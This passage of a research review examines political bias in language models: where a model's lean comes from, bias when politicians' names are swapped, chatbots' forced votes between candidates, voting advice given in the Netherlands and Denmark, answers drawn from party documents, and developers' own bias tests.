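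Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the lean doesn't come mainly from pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMo 3. They found that the base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions on every policy, and that its correlation with the training data was above 0.9.

These findings are compatible because a correlation does not measure the size of a lean. Suppose a base model scores +0.1 on every left-wing policy and −0.1 on every right-wing one, and post-training raises these scores to +0.5 and −0.5. The correlation with the training data stays the same, but the model is five times as far from the centre. Post-training could therefore supply most of the strength of a lean whose direction comes from pretraining. The data for OLMo 3 fit this account. The SFT set leans left more strongly than the pretraining text on five of the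 eight policies, and the DPO set does so on three.

Base models are also hard to place politically, because they haven't learned to answer questions. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop one, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose whichever option came first. The other three gave mostly the same answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so their positions weren't just noise. But this check wouldn't detect a base model that supports nearly every policy.

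In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the small Llama model in the European Parliament simulation. The base version took on the voice of whoever might have written the sentence. It continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, with praise for free enterprise and limited government. It referred to the American Civil Liberties Union, a liberal campaign group, as "we". It called access to abortion a right, but described a plan for public health insurance as a disaster.

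The post-trained version described the two organisations as an outsider would and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. Tam found its answers balanced on every political prompt. A base model can therefore look centrist on average because it imitates partisans from both sides, while a post-trained model can sound neutral because it avoids taking a side.

Tam also looked at the models' internal activity, using a score that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Across the 84 prompts, the scores varied less than a third as much in the post-trained model as in the base model. The post-trained model's scores clustered slightly on the Republican side even though its text was balanced, so the score isn't a good guide to the politics of the output. The base model's scores can't be read as Republican or Democratic, because Tam developed the score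 on the post-trained model.

Tam argues that the leftward lean in other studies may come from their format, because a forced choice between "support" and "oppose" leaves no room to answer that there are good arguments on both sides. This is probably part of the explanation, since Aldahoul and colleagues found only a small lean in longer answers to real users' questions. But the format doesn't explain why forced answers move left after post-training, because the base models had to choose between the same options.

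### Why post-training might move models left

Post-training may move models left because of who takes part in it. Santurkar and colleagues suggested earlier that the workers who write example answers tend to be young, well educated and liberal.

Developers often use a reward model, which scores an assistant's answers so that training can favour the better ones. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that reward models lean left when trained on popular collections of human preferences, and also when trained on data meant to capture only truth, including everyday and scientific facts. Developers could therefore remove every political opinion from their preference data and still end up with a model that leans left.

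Pretraining can also influence post-training through the reward model, which usually starts out as a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different base models kept some of their differences in values after training on the same preferences. A lean that appears only in post-training may therefore come partly from pretraining.

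Lerner and Yvon found that post-training hardly changes which groups' speeches a model predicts well. A developer could therefore remove a model's political lean without improving its predictions for the groups it predicts badly.

### Moving a model left or right

Developers can change a model's lean with a fairly small amount of extra training. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) used DPO to push two post-trained models, Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, to the left or right. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos and presented each in two formats, which gave 20,000 examples. To move a model right, they trained it to agree with the right-wing statements and disagree with the left-wing ones.

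The training shifted the models' answers on most policies. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left, probably because the models started on the left. When the researchers asked for opinionated summaries instead of agreement or disagreement, almost all the models still leaned left. Those trained to move right did too, but less strongly. This result is a reason to doubt that the leftward lean comes only from forcing models to choose an answer.

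All the training examples were in English, but the models' answers also shifted by similar amounts in German, French, Spanish and Italian. Before the extra training, there were also few differences between the models' answers in the five languages. One exception was environmental protection, which models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

The experiments with Chinese news suggest that a political lean spreads more easily between languages that share vocabulary. Training on simplified Chinese had the largest effects in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems overlap with it, and smaller effects in more distant languages. The five European languages share an alphabet and many word fragments, so a company that adjusts its model's politics in English for American users may also change the answers that voters get in Germany or Italy. This is a concern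 in the European Union because the same policy can be mainstream in one country and radical in another.

### Disclosure and rebalancing

Ceron and colleagues recommend that developers document what is in their training data and explain how they chose it. Researchers could then trace a model's behaviour to its sources, and users could decide whether the model suits their purpose.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the European Commission's template, companies list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. Readers could use this list to see whether a company relied on particular newspapers or parliamentary websites, but not to learn what views the documents contain or how often particular politicians are mentioned. To test the claim that training data favour centre parties, researchers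 would need to know how often each member's name appears in the same passage as the name of their group. Companies could publish these counts without releasing the text.

A developer could also rebalance the data. In the Dolma 3 sample, removing 7,936 left-leaning documents would leave equal numbers on both sides. That is 44% of the left-leaning documents but less than 2% of the whole sample. The result would still depend on the classifier, which misses more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, and it would be balanced only by American standards.

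Rebalancing the post-training data might have more effect, because models change most at that stage. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences? (2026)*, models trained on an even mix of examples from two groups with different values mostly ended up without a strong preference for either group's values. The same approach might work for left-wing and right-wing views, though someone would have to decide which positions to include.

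Ceron and colleagues would rather developers disclose the composition of the data than aim for an equal balance or any other ratio. They consider complete neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion the same chance could mean making room for defences of Nazism, which might violate constitutions or human rights.

Balancing opinions would also do little to improve a model's knowledge of politicians. A developer would have to add text that names obscure members together with their parties and groups, such as official biographies and voting records.

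## How deployed systems treat named politicians and parties

A model that leans left on policy questions does not necessarily treat left-wing politicians better. It could favour higher taxes and still fairly summarise a speech by a politician who wants to cut them. Some researchers have therefore tested how a politician's name changes what a model does, and others have asked for voting advice from the chatbots that voters use. The chatbots' party recommendations fit neither a leftward lean nor a pull towards the centre.

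### The same sentence with different names

When Elbouanani and colleagues swapped politicians' names in the same news sentences, the models' labels of positive, neutral or negative changed with the name, when they should have stayed the same. For example, a sentence saying that somebody "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" is equally favourable whoever it is about. The researchers left out sentences that made no sense with another name, such as one about Angela Merkel negotiating a German coalition. They ran the test in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese and collected nearly 25 million labels.

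They measured inconsistency with entropy. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of names for which a model labels a sentence positive, neutral and negative, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Suppose each of eight names is put into the same sentence. If the model gives all eight the same label, the entropy H is 0. If it labels four positive, two neutral and two negative, H is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three labels. A model's inconsistency score is its average entropy over all the sentences, so two sentences with these results would give a score of 0.75.

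Entropy doesn't show which politicians benefit. A model that labels a sentence positive for four left-wing politicians and negative for four right-wing ones has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a model that assigns the same eight labels at random. The researchers therefore also averaged the sentiment for each political alignment.

Average sentiment scores were higher for politicians of the left, centre-left and centre than for those of the right and far right. The pattern appeared in all six languages but was stronger in English, French and Spanish. Sentiment towards Marine Le Pen averaged −0.28 and towards Donald Trump −0.23, on a scale that appears to run from −1 to +1. Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's former Labour prime minister, had one of the highest scores, at +0.12. The lowest scores were much further from zero than the highest, and no politician the paper lists scored above +0.14.

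Researchers who use such a model to measure the tone of news coverage could overestimate how hostile newspapers are to the far right.

Larger models had stronger biases. In Arabic, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was significantly more negative towards far-right politicians, but the 8-billion-parameter version was not. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training text. A model that has learned more about a politician's reputation can also misapply more of it.

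Replacing the real politicians with invented people removed most of the differences between political alignments and slightly improved accuracy. The remaining differences were mainly related to gender and nationality. Invented women scored +0.03 and invented men −0.01. The lowest-scoring names were mostly non-Western, and "Vladimir" was especially common among them. An analyst could also swap the names before classifying a text, though this would not help with tasks that depend on who the person is.

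The experiment provides little evidence about how models treat unfamiliar politicians, because the researchers deliberately chose those whom news articles mentioned most often in each country and political alignment. They reasoned that models are biased about people they have often encountered. The invented names are the closest substitute for politicians with no coverage, and the models treated them far more evenly. A model might therefore judge an obscure legislator like Leena Varik by what her name suggests about her gender and country, rather than by the reputation of her political side, as long as the text didn't mention her party.

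Before the researchers balanced their sample, the politicians they had found in CC-News, a large corpus of online news, came disproportionately from the centre-left, centre, centre-right and right. This tally counts each politician once, so a few famous leaders could not have produced the skew. It gives some support to the idea that news text covers more politicians from mainstream parties, although those parties also have more politicians to cover.

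### Descriptions of political figures

Users ask a model who somebody is more often than they ask how a sentence portrays that person. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) examines how 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East described 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. The researchers first prompted each model with "Tell me about" followed by a name. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

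Researchers tagged political figures with 61 political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and compared how warmly each model described the people with each tag. The models differed mainly in where they fell between progressive pluralism and conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Models prompted in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end. Google's Gemini was far towards that end, and two Arabic-oriented models, Jais and Silma, were at the opposite extreme.

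How favourably a model described political figures varied with both its language and its origin. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave more favourable descriptions of Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. These differences do not correspond to distance from the centre of any parliament, and a model's description of a politician may depend more on foreign policy than on taxes or welfare.

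Elbouanani and colleagues point out that a language model rated the descriptions, so the scores could reflect that model's own bias as well as the text. Their study also leaves out obscure politicians even more thoroughly than the sentence experiment does. Every figure had to have a Wikipedia summary in all six languages, and the researchers checked that each description matched the right person, which excluded cases where a model didn't know whom it was describing.

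### Choosing between two candidates

Ricciuti (2025), in *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, asked four models to vote for one of two named politicians, one from the left and one from the right, in ten European elections. Each model voted 100 times per election, with the order of the names reversed in half of the trials. The table shows totals across the ten elections.

| Model | Left candidate | Right candidate | Refused |
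|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 499 | 11 | 490 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 734 | 86 | 180 |
| Mistral Large | 707 | 293 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 822 | 178 | 0 |

The German pairing suggests that the models were not simply avoiding extremists, although several of the right-wing candidates, such as Le Pen and Geert Wilders, are from the far right. Friedrich Merz leads the mainstream centre-right CDU, but the four models together gave him 11 votes and his Social Democratic opponent, Olaf Scholz, 374. The main exception was Italy, where Claude chose Giorgia Meloni 70 times and Elly Schlein 21 times.

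Refusals also depended on the names. Claude refused to choose between Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon in 94% of the French trials, but refused to vote in only 1% of the German ones. GPT-4o refused in 93% of the Polish trials and 14% of the German ones.

A few elections ended almost level. Gemini split its votes 50–50 between the Czech politicians Jan Hamáček and Tomio Okamura and 51–49 between the Dutch politicians Jesse Klaver and Wilders. When Ricciuti told Gemini to impersonate a "very intelligent and knowledgeable" person, it chose the left candidate at least 98 times in both countries, and when he told it to impersonate a "very stupid and ignorant" person, it chose the right candidate every time. Gemini could evidently tell the candidates apart, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the even splits. It may usually have picked whichever name came first, which would produce an even split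 because the order was reversed half the time.

The personas had a similar effect on Claude, which chose the right-wing candidate in nine of the ten elections when it played the ignorant voter. The models therefore seem to be biased against right-wing voters as well as towards left-wing candidates. The results can't show whether the models prefer centrists, because no election included a centrist as a third option.

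### Voting advice in the Netherlands

About a week before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's Data Protection Authority warned people not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. Its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), compares four chatbots with two established voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, identify the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. The authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for advice.

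The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour, first in more than 56% of cases. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives their shares as 30% and 25%. One chatbot chose one of these two parties in over 80% of cases. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election. If each had 200 profiles, an adviser that matched every profile to its own party would have named one of these two about 13% of the time.

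Among the other parties, the chatbots seldom chose the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, the liberal VVD or the liberal D66, which went on to win the election, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025). They almost never chose the Christian Democratic CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the conservative Protestant SGP or DENK, even for profiles that matched those parties perfectly.

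This is strong evidence against a general pull towards the centre, at least for recommendations, though how strong depends on how the centre is defined. In the European Parliament, D66 and the VVD belong to Renew and the CDA to the EPP, so the chatbots neglected parties from two of the three groups that usually govern. But the members elected for GroenLinks-PvdA sit with S&D and the Greens, which Kreutner and colleagues count as centrist, so only the PVV is far from the centre under every definition.

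The models' political leaning can't explain the result either. Most models lean left when they answer policy questions, yet the party these chatbots recommended most often was on the far right.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the authority's project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick a party that fits the user's side of the spectrum and "seems like a safe choice". The chatbots may also have trouble distinguishing parties with similar views. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were on course to win the most seats, according to polls, so they were prominent choices on their respective sides.

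A chatbot that favours prominent parties can give polarised advice even if it has no preference for extreme positions. Suppose a voter agrees with the CDA on 80% of issues, with the PVV on 70% and with GroenLinks-PvdA on 65%. If the chatbot in effect adds 20 points each for the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, the two best-known parties, and 5 for the CDA, it will recommend the PVV, with 90 points to the CDA's 85. Another CDA voter, whose second-best match is GroenLinks-PvdA, would be sent to that party on the left. Voters in the middle would be divided between the two big parties.

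Prominence is probably not the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, and this fairly young right-wing party gets less press coverage than its rivals. Its positions may be unusually distinctive, or the chatbots may have found information about it on the web.

### Voting advice in Denmark

A Danish study by Stephanie Brandl, Mathias Wessel Tromborg and Frederik Hjorth, summarised in the University of Copenhagen news release *Researchers*, found a different set of favourites. The researchers tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families without giving them any background on Danish politics. The data are from February and March 2026.

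The researchers first had the models answer questions from Danish candidate tests, which work like voting advice applications. Every model's answers placed it at the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. The researchers then created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots to recommend parties to them. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

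The most recommended parties come from the left, centre and right, and do not include the two parties closest to the models' own answers. Moving a model's default answers to the exact centre therefore might not make its recommendations fairer.

Size doesn't explain the Danish pattern either. Venstre is one of the country's oldest and most established parties, and even mainly English training text would mention it more often than the Moderates, whom a former Venstre prime minister founded in 2021. Venstre's name may be part of the problem, because it means "left" in Danish although the party is on the centre-right, while Liberal Alliance's name describes that party's politics accurately. A model with little information about Danish parties might use these names as cues. Brandl notes that nobody knows how much information the chatbots have about Danish politics, and the experiment did not test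 this explanation.

In both countries, most of the test voters came from known party profiles or candidates, so the researchers could see when the advice left out a party. But an ordinary voter with CDA views who receives a well-argued recommendation for the PVV has no sign that another party is a closer match.

### Ordinary questions before an election

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) examines what search engines and chatbots tell people who ask about an election without describing their views. In the week before the 2024 European election, the researchers put neutral questions to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and to ChatGPT and Copilot, from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. One question asked for the best parties in the European Parliament. The researchers counted the politicians, parties and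 groups in the results and compared their shares with polls, the 2019 election results and press coverage.

The search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political group. Its share of mentions on Google was 30 percentage points higher than its share in the polls and 17 points higher than its share of press coverage. ChatGPT, which had no web access in this test, also mentioned the radical right more than polls or past election results would justify, but not more than the press did. One would expect this if the model had learned the press's priorities from its training text.

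ChatGPT and Copilot also mentioned green parties more often than most of the benchmarks would predict. ChatGPT mentioned the mainstream left, the mainstream right and the radical left less often than expected, but these shortfalls were not significant. Damião and colleagues call this pattern "central-leaning" because their charts combine the Greens with the centre. If the Greens count as a party of the left, the result looks more like extra attention to both sides at the expense of the traditional governing parties, much as in the Netherlands.

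The chatbot results are imprecise because the European part of the audit collected 128 answers, about 13 for each combination of country and chatbot, and some were refusals. The researchers also didn't check whether mentions were favourable, so an answer that warned against the AfD would count the same as one that recommended it.

Before the US presidential election that November, the chatbots rarely named a candidate or party, so the researchers looked at which issues the answers raised. Issues that matter much more to Republicans appeared almost twice as often as those that matter much more to Democrats. ChatGPT's selection was still fairly close to the importance the public as a whole gave each issue. Google's was further off. Of its classified results, 83% were on issues that Republicans care about more, or 62% if the economy is excluded.

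Copilot could search the web, so its results give a first indication of how search affects answers. In the American test, its mix of issues was close to that of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In the European test, Copilot was the only one of the six systems in which the radical right didn't come first. Web search can bring in facts that the model never learned, but it can also replace the imbalance in training text with one in search results.

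### Answers based on party documents

A developer can avoid some of these problems by giving a chatbot the parties' own texts. The chatbot wahl.chat used this approach before the German election of February 2025. Michel Schimpf, who launched it, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that it relied on party manifestos and was designed to tell users when a party had not addressed an issue. Users could also check a manifesto's claims with a web search.

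Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how well models relay party positions with and without the right document. They used 485 positions from the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer for the 2025 German and Dutch elections, covering seven German and eight Dutch parties. Each position came with a short explanation based on the party's own words. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash for each party's position and varied the evidence they gave the models.

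Three smaller models judged whether the answers were faithful to the evidence, impartial and suitably certain. The table gives the average German scores.

| Condition | Evidence in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A clear statement of the party's position | 97% |
| Noisy | The same statement among four irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Counterfactual | An opposing party's position under this party's name | Within 1 point of baseline |
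| Absent | Nothing | 86% |
| Vague | A text that hides the party's position | 85% |
| Contradictory | The statement and a conflicting one | 80% |

When models were given a clear document, scores differed little between parties. German parties, including small and unusual ones, scored between 94% and 99%. Supplying documents therefore makes up for most of what a model hasn't stored about a party. But in the counterfactual condition, models generally repeated the evidence even when it came from the party's opponents, which the benchmark counted as correct. A voting tool that retrieves the wrong manifesto will probably give the wrong position too.

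When the evidence was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that they had no evidence but often answered anyway from stored knowledge. Those answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. The benchmark counts them as failures, which is debatable, since a voter might prefer a probably correct answer with a clear warning to no answer. Claude's 93% is much higher than the best score on the large German test of 64 parties, but the two scores are hard to compare because Claude answered only selectively and this benchmark left out the tiny parties.

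Vague and contradictory documents caused more serious problems because the models gave less warning. The models often described positions that the vague texts didn't contain. GPT-5.4 and Qwen frequently adopted whichever passage came first in contradictory German texts. These conditions are probably closer to real use than the baseline, since parties write vaguely and a web search can easily return an old manifesto next to a new one.

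In earlier tests summarised by Peters and colleagues, systems that retrieve party documents and chatbots in public use also deviated from the parties' official positions in 25% to 54% of cases, with differences between parties. Their own test doesn't include the search step, so it can't show whether a system would find a small party's documents. Retrieval also had mixed results for individual members of the Swiss parliament.

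Giving a model documents also doesn't stop it from toning down what a party says. The models were least impartial here, and the differences between parties were largest for the AfD and Die Linke. The SPD's language changed least when the researchers removed the party labels, and the AfD's results improved most. Peters and colleagues think models rewrite political language in a neutral register close to the SPD's own. That would pull the tone towards the centre even when the model reports the position correctly.

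The size of this effect is uncertain. Before the test, the researchers had a model rewrite the parties' explanations to a standard length, which more than doubled the density of intensifying words such as "massive" and "radical". Some of the toning down the judges counted may therefore have brought the text closer to what the party originally wrote. The judges also disagreed more about tone than about the other parts of impartiality, and no human checked their scores. The differences between parties were much smaller when the answers were in English instead of the original language.

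### Missing knowledge or famous names?

Thin coverage could cause many of these failures, but no one has varied the amount of text about a party and measured the effect on a chatbot's advice. The closest evidence comes from new parties. In the test by Peters and colleagues, Claude and Qwen were less likely to answer from stored knowledge about the BSW, a German party founded in 2024, than about older parties. Qwen answered from stored knowledge most often for Die Linke. Having little stored knowledge about the BSW may have made the models more cautious.

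Knowing little about a party seems to have made the models worse at handling conflicting documents. They tended to merge contradictory statements from the BSW, or from the Dutch BBB, into one position instead of reporting the conflict. A model that knows roughly what a party stands for can notice that one of two passages looks out of place. Peters and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively. The BSW had usable explanations for only 17 of the 38 German statements, so its topics may have been easier or harder than those of its rivals. The models also handled contradictory evidence badly for the CDU/CSU, which is well known.

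Thin coverage should do the most damage in local elections, since many local parties have little more than a website. In February 2026, the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) prepared answers to a member of parliament's questions about AI-generated voting tools for that year's municipal elections. Its briefing note, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), refers to local news reports that such tools had shown parties that don't exist and asked about issues outside a council's powers. The creator of keus.nl, the tool at the centre of the reports, took it offline and said on the site that it still had too many defects. A model that has little information and doesn't decline to answer would be expected to invent parties, but a badly designed tool could make the same mistake with a well-informed model,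 and the note doesn't establish the cause.

The Dutch national results have at least three possible causes. The chatbots may not have known the smaller parties' positions, may have known them but favoured famous names, or may have been poor at comparing a long profile with many parties. A researcher could tell these causes apart by giving the same profiles to the same chatbots with three different prompts. The next table shows whether the chatbot should find the right party if only one cause applies.

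| Prompt | Missing knowledge | Preference for famous names | Poor comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party names only | No | No | No |
| Names and positions | Yes | No | No |
| Positions under labels such as "Party A" | Yes | Yes | No |

The remedy depends on the cause. Better documents would fix missing knowledge but not a preference for famous names. If the chatbot makes the comparison poorly, it should only explain the questions and pass the user's answers to an ordinary voting advice application, which calculates the match with a fixed formula. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a tool of this kind, in which researchers write the explanations in advance. Jianlong Zhu of Saarland University, whose team studied people using a chatbot for this purpose, found that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy it and feel better informed.

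Van der Burgt would prefer general chatbots to refuse voting advice, as they do requests for help with weapons. Refusal would prevent bad recommendations, but the forced votes showed that models refuse unevenly. It also wouldn't improve answers to factual questions about small parties. The Dutch government can do little to impose either solution. According to the ministry's note, the government has no power to ban or regulate AI voting tools, and an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, describes talks with chatbot companies as a way to make up for gaps in national law.

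### Developers' own tests

AI companies also publish tests of political bias, but these focus on how a model discusses opinions. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from different political angles. A grading model checks the answers for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side and dismissing the user's view. Anthropic's test, published a month later, has 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge other views and whether the model refuses.

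Both tests would catch a chatbot that writes a good essay for one side and a poor one for the other, but not one that never recommends the CDA. Both were designed mainly around American politics, where two parties dominate. OpenAI also left web search out of its test. A model could get a perfect score on both tests without being able to name any member of the European Parliament, because neither measures how much a model knows about minor parties or ordinary legislators.

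Developers could test this before each election with the material that voting advice applications already publish. They could ask the model about every party on the ballot, with and without web search, and report how often it was right, was wrong or said it didn't know. These figures would need to be separate for each party, because an overall average would hide poor answers about smaller parties. Developers could also give the model voter profiles whose matching parties are known and publish how often it recommended each party.
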